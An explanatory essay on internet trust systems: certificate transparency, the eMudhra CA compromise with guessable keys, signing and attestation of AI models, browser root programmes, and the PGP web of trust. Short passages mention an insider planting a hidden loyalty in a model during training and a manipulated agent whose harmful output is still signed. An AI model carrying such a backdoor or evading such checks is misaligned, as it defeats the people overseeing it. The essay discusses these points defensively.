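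Deployment is well short of that. Browsers' logging rules haven't required witness signatures, and the web still relies on separate log operators and on comparing heads after the fact. Witnessing has gone further in smaller systems. Sigsum, a log for software signatures, lets whoever checks a signature require a chosen number of witnesses, for example. Witnessing may reach the web through a new kind of certificate. Zeltser reports that Google and Cloudflare are working on certificates for Chrome that carry proof of their inclusion in a CA's published tree, though broad browser trust was unlikely before 2027. The draft design also provides for outside co-signers.

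### eMudhra's one-byte keys

The October 2026 compromise of the Indian CA eMudhra tested the strengths and limits of logging. In April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, a scripted procedure for generating CA keys in front of witnesses. According to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, the company says an error in the ceremony produced a second, weak set of keys, which ended up on browsers' trust lists in place of the intended ones.

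The weak keys belonged to eight intermediate certificates, six for websites and two for signing software. In May 2025 Sectigo, the successor to Comodo's certificate business, also signed all eight. Programs that trusted Sectigo's root therefore accepted eMudhra's intermediates even if they had never listed eMudhra as a trusted authority.

Helme (2026) explains in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that eMudhra's eight private keys were small enough to guess. In this type of cryptography, a private key is a number, d, and the public key is a point on a curve, which software finds by adding together d copies of a fixed starting point, G. Working backwards from the point to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities. eMudhra's eight values were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Helme computed 1 × G, 2 × G,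 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps, and recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second.

The certificates otherwise looked normal, because the point 4 × G is a valid public key and the certificate that contained it passed every structural check. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the flaw went undetected for about 18 months.

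On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne reported the flaw and proved it by signing the same short message with each of the eight keys. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the company received the report at 18:05 UTC and blocked the keys that evening without requiring a browser update. Jackson reports in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received it at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra says it revoked the certificates within 14 hours of discovery.

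By then the keys had been open to anyone for a year and a half, so fast blocking couldn't rule out earlier attacks, but the logs could for most browser users. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* found no log entries for the intermediates in that period. It concludes that attackers could not have used the keys against Chrome, Edge, Firefox or Safari, which all refuse unlogged website certificates. This conclusion assumes that no log operator falsely promised to log a certificate. It also depends partly on timing, because Firefox had begun enforcing logging on desktop computers only in February 2025, two months before the ceremony.

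The empty logs don't show whether forged certificates were used against other software. Helme lists curl (a common download tool), Python, Java, the version-control program git and most package managers among the programs that by default check neither the logs nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate. An attacker would still need to intercept the program's traffic. But many installers download a script and run it without a separate signature check, so one forged certificate could be enough to run the attacker's code. Build systems are especially at risk because they fetch code automatically while holding cloud credentials and signing keys. The servers and agents in an AI deployment typically depend on this kind of software, so they mostly lacked the protection that browser users had.

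For the two software-signing keys, the absence of log entries doesn't show that they went unused. Browsers don't demand proof of logging for signed programs, and Zeltser notes that conventional code signing has no public log like the one for websites.

India's computer emergency response team had seen no malicious use by 21 October, but Otto reports that it is unknown whether anyone used the keys. The repair was also slow outside the browsers. Linux distributions, Go, Node.js and Python's certificate bundle released updates within days, but other updates were still pending. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that many products carry their own lists of trusted CAs and most organisations have no inventory of them. The original intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a forgotten device could keep trusting them until then. On 30 October Cloudflare's *4 real?*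 (2026) was still tracking attempted exploitation and the part of the internet that remained exposed.

eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the website-certificate business. In November it revoked eight more intermediates, because the investigation could not document that staff had handled their private keys safely, according to Krčmář, in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*. Those revocations resulted from missing paperwork rather than a demonstrated weakness. A public log records the certificates a key has signed, but the safety of the key itself still depends on records that the CA keeps.

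### Signed models

The same method can protect an AI model's files. Sigstore, a free signing service that the Linux Foundation launched in 2021, applies Certificate Transparency's design to software. A developer logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub. Sigstore's CA, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key and expires within minutes. The developer's computer signs the file, destroys the key so that no one can steal it later, and adds a permanent entry to Sigstore's public log, Rekor.

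The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool in 2025 that does this for models. A model usually consists of many files, including the weights in several pieces, the settings, and the table that turns text into numbers. The tool computes a fingerprint of each file and signs a list of the fingerprints. A server can then check every file before loading the model.

Checking a model file against a public log of signatures catches someone who swaps the file after its release. It can't catch an insider who planted a secret loyalty during training and then released the model normally, because the signature on that model is genuine. Someone who takes over the developer's account can also obtain a valid signature, and so could whoever administers the accounts. The log makes that signature visible, but the developer has to notice an entry they didn't make.

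The bigger weakness is enforcement. Certificate Transparency protected Chrome's users from eMudhra's keys because Chrome refuses unlogged certificates. Software that loads models generally accepts unsigned ones, and Zeltser describes Sigstore's adoption as uneven outside Linux Foundation projects. A company could set its own servers to load only weights whose fingerprints appear in an outside log. To run altered weights, an administrator would then have to publish their fingerprint or change the servers' settings, so the power to change those settings would need the same protection as the weights.

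### Which model is running?

People who use a model over the internet see its answers but not its files, so the operator can sign and log one set of weights and run another. It can also run the logged weights with secret standing instructions, or send most users to the logged model and a few to a different one. xAI published Grok's instructions in 2025, but a published file by itself can't show users which instructions the servers load. Comparing answers provides weak evidence because the same model often answers the same question differently.

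*Remote attestation* addresses this with a key that the manufacturer builds into a chip. As the server starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, beginning with the lowest layer. That software can then take fingerprints of the weights and standing instructions before loading them. A user's device sends a new random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report from an unmodified server. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the fingerprints in a public log. The report also has to include the key that will encrypt the connection, because otherwise the operator could pass the check with an unmodified server and send the conversation to another one.

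Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, combines these parts. Apple logs the fingerprints of its server software, and the user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running software from the log, just as a browser rejects unlogged certificates.

Attestation covers only what the hardware and the attested software measure. If the server program can accept new instructions after it starts, an administrator can change the model's behaviour without changing the fingerprints. The software has to reject such changes or add them to the attestation report, and outsiders need access to its code to check which it does.

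The user must also trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. The attack requires physical access, which an outside intruder rarely has but the operator of a data centre always does. Attestation is therefore strongest when a different organisation has custody of the machines.

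A related technique is to sign the model's answers. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the software around an agent computes a fingerprint of each output and signs it with a key that the agent cannot use. After an incident, an investigator can establish which organisation released the exact text. The signature does not show whether the text was safe, and if an attacker has manipulated the agent, the software will still sign the harmful output. The design also depends on the operator running that software honestly, which is the assumption that attestation is meant to test.

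Liu and Yu also consider agents that hand work to agents at other organisations. If only the receiving organisation signs the record of the handover, anyone who steals its key can falsely claim that any other organisation assigned the task. If both organisations must sign, the thief needs both keys. In a local test of 30 tasks, the extra signatures and checks raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds, or about 5%. The design needs no public log, but it needs a registry of approved organisations. Someone who can add a false organisation to that registry can obtain signatures that pass every check.

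## Browser makers as judges of the certificate authorities

The web has registries of this kind too, since every browser relies on a list of root certificates it may trust. Browser and operating-system makers each decide which certificate authorities (CAs) belong on their list through a process called a *root programme*. Browser makers therefore coordinate the certificate system, because they decide which CAs' signatures are accepted.

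The major browser makers used that power quickly in 2011, all dropping DigiNotar within days of each other, according to *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024). But DigiNotar's business was mostly Dutch, and nobody disputed that an intruder had taken it over. Disciplining a CA is harder when much of the web depends on it and it denies having done any harm.

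### From application to removal

Chrome's programme opened in 2022. Before that, Chrome mostly relied on the operating system's list and added its own restrictions. The current rules, in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), require a CA that applies to have generated its root key within the past five years, to supply an auditor's report on how it generated the key, and to have passed at least one full audit. Google accepts a root only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it.

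Once on the list, the CA needs a full audit every year. It must publicly report every breach of the rules, however small the effect, and if it misses a deadline for fixing the problem, it must file a second report about the delay. Google can order extra audits and normally expects answers to its questions within 14 days. In 2015, CNNIC gave an intermediate certificate to an outside company, and a CA now needs Google's approval before doing this. If a CA is sold, Chrome may not continue to trust it.

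Mozilla's staff likewise review each CA's audits and incident reports. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* lists grounds for refusing a CA, including lying, hiding the extent of a problem and repeating a failure that the CA said it had fixed. Mozilla may also refuse a CA for reasons not on the list.

Removing a root overnight would break every website that uses the CA, so browser makers often reject only certificates issued after a cut-off date. Older ones keep working until they expire. A CA writes the issue date on its own certificates and could backdate them, so Chrome uses the earliest timestamp from a transparency log instead. Google removes the root once the old certificates have all expired. A company that still trusts the CA can override the decision by installing the root on its own computers.

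### Four lists that matter

The Linux Foundation's *The View from Here* names six organisations with root programmes: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Cisco. The first four cover nearly all web browsing. Google's Chrome had roughly 70% of page views worldwide in 2025, Apple's Safari about 15%, Microsoft's Edge about 5% and Mozilla's Firefox a little over 2%, according to StatCounter.

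These figures only approximate the reach of each list. Chrome on iPhones uses Apple's list because Apple's policies don't allow Google's, so Google's list covers somewhat less than Chrome's share and Apple's covers more than Safari's. Mozilla's list matters far more than Firefox's share suggests, because many Linux distributions also use it.

The lists also differ. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou) reports that Microsoft's list had 432 roots in 2022, 247 of them on neither Apple's list nor Mozilla's. Apple's list had 159 roots and Mozilla's had 158, and only a handful were unique to each. Grindal and colleagues found that Microsoft's extra CAs included ones run by the Dutch, Saudi, Swedish, Swiss and Thai governments.

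A dishonest CA that only Microsoft accepts endangers only the people whose software uses Microsoft's list. However, a CA that wants to sell certificates to ordinary websites needs all the major programmes to accept it, because few shops or banks would buy a certificate that fails for a large share of their visitors. This works like a unanimous approval rule, since any one of the major programmes can put the CA out of business by rejecting it.

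### Symantec, 2017–2018

Symantec had bought several of the web's oldest CAs, including VeriSign and Thawte. In January 2015 its CAs accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates. That September, Google discovered that Thawte had issued a certificate for google.com as part of a test. In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public forum drew attention to more questionable certificates.

Symantec at first reported 127 faulty certificates. Google said that the number grew with each round of questions, to at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Google also found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations cause it to issue certificates, had not supervised them properly, and had not promptly disclosed what it knew about their shortcomings. Comodo's attacker had exploited the same weakness in 2011.

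On 23 March 2017, Google proposed that each new version of Chrome shorten the accepted life of Symantec's certificates, from 33 months down to nine, so that websites would have to replace them. It also wanted Chrome to stop displaying the company names in Symantec's "extended validation" certificates, for which the certificate authority is supposed to check a customer's legal identity.

Symantec replied the next day in a statement that *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces in full. The company called Google's announcement irresponsible and the figure of 30,000 untrue. It said that only 127 certificates had been wrongly issued and that they had harmed no consumers. It also said it had dropped the partner responsible and ended its partner programme, and complained that Google had singled it out when other CAs had made mistakes too.

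The two figures probably measure different things. Symantec counted certificates shown to be wrong, while Google counted those that were unreliable because the checks behind them were inadequate. The second count is more relevant for a coordinator, since a browser has to decide whether to trust certificates before anyone has shown them to be false. But Symantec's claim that no consumer had been harmed was also relevant to how fast Google should act, and Google's case was about risk rather than known victims.

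Within days Symantec promised to reissue its customers' certificates free of charge if Google went ahead. CyberScoop's *Symantec says it will reissue digital certs distrusted by Chrome* described the dispute as a game of chicken in which Symantec had backed down. The final plan, from July, was considerably milder than the first (Böck, 2017, *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*). According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), in April 2018 Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 everything from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert instead of rebuilding it.

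Google disciplined Symantec, the largest CA on the market, but the process took 19 months from the first proposal, and Google made concessions. One commenter had pointed out that many of Google's own certificates depended on a Symantec root. The final plan exempted a small number of intermediate CAs that other organisations ran and had audited independently.

Much of the burden fell on website owners. One owner, whose site had stopped working when Google acted against another CA, StartCom, objected that Google was again punishing bystanders for a quarrel over procedure. Another participant answered that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, none of its certificates can be relied on. The gradual timetable was a compromise between these positions, and it left Chrome's users relying on doubtful certificates for longer than immediate distrust would have.

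### Entrust, 2024

Entrust was a much smaller test. In *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, Hardman places it among the top twenty CAs by number of valid certificates, with hundreds of thousands in use. But its customers included many large organisations, and the case against it rested on rule violations rather than a security breach.

Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's root programme, publicly asked Entrust to report on its failures by 7 June. On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures, unkept promises and a lack of measurable progress. Google later moved the cut-off from the end of October to 11 November to match a Chrome release. Chrome would still accept certificates issued before that date until they expired.

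Entrust's defence was more conciliatory than Symantec's. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said that the company had misread an industry requirement and had issued more faulty certificates while trying to fix the problem, but that none of them was a security matter. The rules required Entrust to revoke such certificates within five days, but it had given customers extra time. The company admitted that fully keeping its earlier promises could have helped prevent the trouble, and described new review boards and a reorganised compliance team.

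The delay in revoking the certificates was more serious than the errors in them. A wrong entry in a certificate may be harmless, but a CA that puts off revocation because it would inconvenience customers may do the same after a real attack. Mozilla reached its own decision a month after Google. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Mozilla set its cut-off at 30 November, and Apple also dropped Entrust.

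Entrust first tried to keep its customers by arranging to check applicants on behalf of another CA, SSL.com, which would verify control of the website, issue the certificates and take responsibility for any failures. Mozilla supported this. In early 2025, Entrust left the market as Symantec had, by selling its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

The decision also affected software that the browser makers don't control. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, warned that many programs on Linux and other open-source systems use Mozilla's list. Some of that software can only accept or reject a root and can't apply a cut-off date, so it could reject certificates that Mozilla meant to keep accepting.

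### Faster action in 2026

Google blocked eMudhra's weak intermediates and soon removed one of the company's two roots from Chrome's list of trusted roots. The second root had no known weak key, but Google said in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys convincingly enough to rule out a wider problem. Chrome would therefore reject certificates from the second root if their first log timestamp was later than 16 November, 30 days after the original report. Microsoft also withdrew trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

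The burden of proof had shifted to the CA, so Google had to show only that eMudhra had failed to prove the second root safe, not that the root was unsafe. Acting quickly was also less disruptive than in Symantec's case, because eMudhra was far smaller and had already announced it was leaving the market.

On 3 December 2026 Google went further and changed the rules for CAs that had done nothing wrong. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting P-256 keys, a common type of CA key that uses 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. If any CA in a website's chain has such a key, Chrome users will see a full-page warning instead of the site. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that operators have to check the intermediate CAs as well.

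Google justified the step by saying that moving to cryptography that quantum computers can't break has become more urgent. It recommends replacement CA keys that meet an existing US government standard, CNSA 1.0, which allows larger elliptic-curve keys. A powerful enough quantum computer could break those too, so the change is a temporary measure until the new certificates based on published trees are ready. Google advises websites to replace their own P-256 keys but does not require it.

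The notice gives CAs and their customers 102 days. A CA can keep its P-256 keys, but its certificates will then fail in the browser that most people use, so in practice one company's decision binds every CA that serves the public web.

### Article 45: who should approve the authorities?

The European Union tried to take part of this power away from browser makers. Its eIDAS regulation of 2014 had created "qualified" website certificates, which state the legal identity of the person or company behind a site. National governments supervise the issuers, but browsers did not have to accept the certificates. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity to users.

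Supporters, including European certificate providers, argued that a few mostly American companies were deciding which European firms could vouch for websites, under rules those companies had written. They said government supervision would at least be based on law, and firms could appeal decisions in court. They also expected that showing a site's legal owner would help people avoid fraud.

By November 2023 negotiators had a near-final text that would have stopped browsers from imposing security requirements on these certificates beyond those in EU standards. Several hundred researchers signed an open letter against it, and Mozilla campaigned alongside other technology companies. They feared that any member state could approve a CA, have it sign a false certificate for any website, and read the traffic of people throughout the EU, and that browser makers would be unable to remove the CA.

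This objection is the any-one-of-n problem applied to governments. If each of the 27 member states had an independent 1% chance of abusing the power in a given year, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one would. The 1% is again only an illustration, but the danger was real. Grindal and colleagues describe how Kazakhstan's government made people install a root certificate that it could use to spy on them, and they argue that governments have to count as potential attackers. Each side in the dispute accused the other of concentrating power, whether in the browser makers or in the state.

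The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, has been in force since 20 May 2024. Article 45 obliges browsers to recognise qualified certificates and show the certified identity in a user-friendly way, with a temporary exemption for small new browser companies. A new Article 45a lets a browser maker act against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

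The legislators also added a recital, an explanatory passage, saying that these duties leave browser makers free to secure websites and encrypt traffic as they think best. This separates the question of who owns a website from that of which key encrypts the connection to it. Under the European technical standard ETSI TS 119 411-5, for example, a site can keep an ordinary certificate from a CA on the browser's list and add a qualified certificate tied to it, which the browser uses only to display the owner's name. A false qualified certificate could then mislead visitors about the owner, but couldn't by itself let a government read their traffic.

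Government approval has not become a way onto Chrome's list. Google's 2026 policy accepts audits under European standards only "on a discretionary basis", and applicants must also meet Google's other rules. The compromise relies on a recital, which guides how courts read a law but does not itself create rights, so a court could still decide that recognising a certificate means more than displaying a name.

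### Has authority moved to the browser makers?

Hardman argues that a handful of browser vendors are now the final judges of whether a CA is trustworthy, and that transparency logs have added more administrators to the system instead of removing the need to trust them. The evidence supports most of this, but browser makers have always chosen the root lists, so no CA ever had a right to be on them. They have since begun to write detailed rules, watch the logs and remove large CAs.

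The clearest sign of the change is that browser makers lost a vote on a new rule and then imposed it anyway. CAs and browser makers agree common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, where a proposal needs the support of a majority of the browser makers and two-thirds of the CAs. In September 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but only 35% of the CAs did, so it failed. Apple then announced that it would impose the limit itself, and Mozilla and Google followed.

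Browser makers and CAs rarely oppose each other openly. A majority of browser makers voted against a majority of CAs on only 15 of the 192 ballots that Grindal and colleagues examined. That may mean the two groups usually agree, or that CAs seldom oppose rules they expect browser makers to impose anyway. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved a 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes, to take full effect by 2029.

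Every CA on the list can still sign certificates, but the power to decide which CAs may sign has become more concentrated in practice. CyberScoop reported in 2017 that three of the seven engineers working on the Symantec proposal could in theory adopt it under Chrome's procedure for code changes.

This concentration adds little risk for the browser's own users. Google writes Chrome, so a dishonest Google could already read what people type without forging a certificate. Controlling the root list does give Google a lot of extra power over the CAs and the websites that depend on them. Whoever writes the software that counts approvals for an AI deployment is in a similar position, because they could bypass the approval rule no matter how carefully someone else had chosen the key holders.

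### What keeps browser makers in check

Grindal and colleagues consider browser makers good representatives of their users, partly because they "do not participate in the CA market" and so gain nothing by excluding a CA unfairly. That is wrong about Google, which runs Google Trust Services, a CA that the paper mentions as a supplier of Cloudflare's certificates. No evidence suggests that Google removed Symantec or Entrust to win their customers, and Mozilla reached similar conclusions from the public record. Google still has a conflict of interest, which makes the other checks more important.

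The first of these is the existence of several programmes. Mozilla made a separate decision on Entrust, with its own reasons and date, which made Google's more credible. But the programmes are not fully independent. In the Symantec case, Gerv (2017) told Mozilla's forum that Mozilla would adopt Google's dates unless it decided otherwise by the end of July, because acting earlier would have meant websites breaking in Firefox first. Mozilla has also long received most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Acceptance by another programme can't rescue a CA that Chrome has rejected, so having several programmes protects users against a careless one better than it protects CAs against an unfair one.

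Public proceedings are a stronger check. CAs must publish their incident reports, outsiders can question them, and Google posted its Symantec proposal on an open forum. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says comments from CAs changed its plan to limit how long a root may stay on the list. But openness is partly voluntary. Google noted in 2017 that neither Apple nor Microsoft announced changes in trust in advance, and Google's own policy leaves decisions to its "sole discretion".

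Discretion can still be useful. Browser makers removed the CA TrustCor in 2022 after public concern about its ownership and possible links to intelligence services. Hardman points out that a CA can become untrustworthy without being hacked. A programme that required proof of a false certificate would have had to leave TrustCor in place, but discretion would also let a programme remove a CA on mere suspicion.

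The evidence the programmes rely on is weaker than the rules suggest. Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* objects that CAs choose and pay their own auditors. Unmitigated Risk adds elsewhere that the auditors are usually accountants, who check samples of evidence the CA provides. Two such audits missed eMudhra's weak keys. Root programmes also cost browser makers money and have to compete with commercial projects for staff. These problems make a programme more likely to remove a bad CA too slowly than to condemn a good one too quickly. Unmitigated Risk counts one major removal every 1.23 years on average.

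Users can switch browsers if one blocks too many websites, which is why Google feared acting alone against Symantec. It wrote that when only one browser rejects a CA, people often blame the browser. Two executives at Comodo, which was offering Symantec's customers free replacement certificates, told CyberScoop they expected people to blame the website instead, since most have never heard of CAs. Users respond when sites don't load, but they can't easily tell when a browser trusts too many CAs. Switching also achieves nothing when the browser makers act together, or on an iPhone, where the new browser uses the same Apple list of trusted CAs.

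Businesses can protect themselves a little better by pinning keys, as Chrome did for Google's own sites in 2011. But Hardman reports that in May 2026 Google Cloud told its customers to stop pinning its intermediate and website certificates, because routine changes would break their connections. It told them to make sure they trusted all of Google's roots instead.

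## Why the PGP web of trust was little used

Browser makers choose the certificate authorities for all their users. Phil Zimmermann, who released the encryption program PGP in 1991, tried to do without such a coordinator. In 1992 he added a scheme, which became known as the *web of trust*, in which users vouch for one another's keys and each user decides whose word to accept. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* describes it as an attempt to replace the web's central certificate authorities by letting each user choose whom to trust.

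People use PGP mainly to encrypt email and to sign email and software. Its format became an open standard, OpenPGP, whose best-known free implementation is GnuPG. To vouch for someone, a user checks that a key belongs to that person, usually by meeting them and comparing the key's fingerprint, and then signs the key. Most users who do this upload the signed key to a *keyserver*, a public directory. Anyone can upload a key under any name, so a key's listing is not evidence of who owns it.

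### One trusted signer or three

Suppose Alice wants to write to Frank, whom she has never met, and finds a key with his name on a keyserver. She has met Bob and signed his key, so GnuPG treats it as *valid*, meaning that it belongs to Bob. But Bob may be careless about whose keys he signs, so Alice gives him a separate rating as an introducer, which can be full, marginal or none.

*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes GnuPG's default rule, which accepts a key signed by one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones. If Alice rates Bob as fully trusted and Bob has signed Frank's key, GnuPG accepts the key. If she rates Bob as marginally trusted, Frank's key stays unverified until two more marginally trusted introducers, say Carol and Dan, have also signed it.

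Accepting Frank's key doesn't make him an introducer. Before relying on his signature on Grace's key, Alice must decide how carefully he checks people's identities. The path from Alice through Bob and Frank to Grace has three steps, and GnuPG allows at most five. A five-step path would require Alice to rate four people, most of whom she has probably never met.

The three-signature rule can be quite strong. If, for example, a marginal introducer wrongly signs a false key one time in ten, and the three make mistakes independently, all three will sign the same false key one time in a thousand. Early versions of PGP required only two marginal introducers, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, which would make it one in a hundred. The mistakes may not be independent, though, since a good forged passport could fool all three introducers. Users could change the number required, but those who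 didn't used the approval rule the programmers had picked.

PGP's design does better than the browser's on the smallest-group test. To fool Alice, an attacker needs one introducer she fully trusts or three she marginally trusts, and only Alice can change which introducers she trusts. A corrupt introducer endangers only the people who rely on him, whereas a corrupt certificate authority endangers every browser user. Ulrich and colleagues thought an attacker would be unlikely to succeed by inventing hundreds of people to sign a false key, because Alice would have to rate the invented people by hand before their signatures counted.

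### Two million keys, 45,000 connected

The web of trust depends on people signing each other's keys. Ulrich and colleagues took a snapshot of the main keyserver network in December 2009 and found 2,725,504 keys. Only 325,410 of them, about 12%, were valid keys that had given or received a valid signature. The largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other contained 44,952 keys. This was 1.6% of all the keys, or about 2% after excluding expired and revoked keys.

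These percentages somewhat understate how many people took part. The keyservers never deleted anything, so the total includes abandoned keys, and one person could have several keys. Keys outside the connected group could also be of some use, since about 92,000 of them could be reached from inside it through a chain of signatures. But growth in the number of keys doesn't seem to have helped. In January 1996, when there were far fewer keys, about a third had a signature from at least one other key.

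Even inside the connected group, the default rule excluded many paths. The best-placed key could reach 40,100 others within five steps, and three-quarters of keys could reach at most about 30,500. These are upper limits, because they assume the user fully trusts everyone along the way. Most keys in the group had signatures from only one or two others, so Alice usually couldn't take the safer route through three marginal introducers and would have had to rely completely on one person.

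Certificate authorities had also reappeared, among them the German publisher Heise, which ran a service that had signed 23,813 of its readers' keys. Only 2,578 of those keys were in the connected group, so many people apparently got one signature from an institution but did not exchange signatures with others. Ulrich and colleagues advised newcomers to get a signature from a certificate authority because it would make their keys much easier to verify.

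But the web did not depend on these authorities. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the keys of Heise and two other authorities from their data, 42,455 keys remained connected. Removing the 240 best-connected keys left about 40,000 connected. Very few people did the work the web of trust required, but for them it was as decentralised as Zimmermann had hoped.

### Two experiments with beginners

Two laboratory studies help explain why most people never got as far as vouching for keys. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0 on twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain the difference between public-key and ordinary cryptography. The participants played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send five colleagues a secret itinerary in a signed, encrypted email.

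Only a third of the participants completed the task. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, which made it unreadable to their colleagues. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of those believed that the program had encrypted it automatically.

Whitten and Tygar left vouching out of the skills they tested because they considered it important but not essential. Their set-up still included a very small web of trust, because the fictional campaign manager had signed all five colleagues' keys. Of the eight participants who fetched those keys, three wondered whether to trust them, and only one noticed the manager's signature and took it as a reason to trust the keys. None used PGP's labels for validity and trust. Whitten and Tygar suggested hiding those labels from beginners, who they thought would tend to trust every key they found. This would have made PGP easier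 to learn, but it would also have hidden the web of trust from most users.

Sixteen years later, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) reported worse results with Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to services such as Gmail. The researchers recruited ten pairs of friends and put the two friends in each pair in separate rooms. They asked one to send the other tax details in an encrypted email, and the other then had to reply with an encrypted code. Participants could search the internet for help and had 30 to 45 minutes.

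Only one of the ten pairs succeeded. It took the full 45 minutes and was the only pair in which somebody had already learned about public-key cryptography. Only one of the other nine pairs exchanged public keys, and they didn't know what to do next. One participant emailed a friend his private key, which is meant to stay secret, along with its password. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

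Both studies were small, and all 20 of Ruoti and colleagues' participants were university students. The researchers wanted the test repeated with technical professionals. But the participants were educated, the researchers had supplied the software and a reason to use it, and most still failed at the steps that come before vouching.

### Junk signatures, June 2019

The web of trust had no authorities, but its users shared a network of keyservers, where anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent. The servers copied every addition to each other and removed nothing, which made it hard for a government or an attacker to make a key disappear. Transparency logs are also append-only, but unlike the keyservers, they generally accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority.

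In June 2019 somebody used this to flood the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers, Robert Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with worthless signatures. One key received nearly 150,000, according to Decipher's *OpenPGP certificate attack worries experts*. The signatures made the keys so large that GnuPG could stop working when it tried to import them, but they didn't make any false key look valid. Gillmor explains in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that the problem was difficult to fix because of how the servers kept their copies identical.

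GnuPG's developers responded within about two weeks. Koch (2019), in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*, announced that when the program downloaded a key from a keyserver, it would now ignore signatures by anyone other than the key's owner, unless the user added a line to a settings file. In his note on the change, preserved in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, Koch acknowledged that it made keyservers unusable for getting keys for the web of trust.

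GnuPG had two full-time developers and one contractor at the time. In one release, they cut the web of trust off from its main source of signatures for every user who upgraded and didn't change the settings. They had a good reason, since the old default could break people's software, and they didn't choose which keys anyone should trust. But Alice's careful ratings of Bob, Carol and Dan would no longer affect a newly downloaded key, because GnuPG would discard their signatures before applying her rule.

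Some projects needed those signatures. Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, uses them when its software installer fetches a missing key. In October, Schwartz (2019), in *pacman-key*, proposed overriding GnuPG's new default for the installer, and complained that GnuPG could have rejected only the oversized keys. Arch's users didn't have to know about the problem, because the installer's maintainers dealt with it.

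### Debian and the Linux kernel

In December 2025, someone on a security mailing list asked whether anything still used the web of trust. One reply suggested Debian (another version of Linux), and Funk (2025), in *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In both projects, vouching controls access to something valuable.

A Debian developer can upload software that will run on a vast number of computers. According to the Debian Wiki, developers sign their uploads, and a newcomer's key needs signatures from at least two existing members. The applicant must meet those members in person and show a passport or other identification. By 2025 Debian also accepted endorsements from several members in place of the signatures, according to its checklist for applicants. At the end of 2016, Debian's active keyrings held about 1,500 keys, while the public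 keyservers held over four million.

The kernel developers built their web after a 2011 break-in at kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) asked developers who wanted their access back to have other developers sign their keys. Applicants still need signatures from at least two people who already have accounts, according to *Getting a kernel.org account*.

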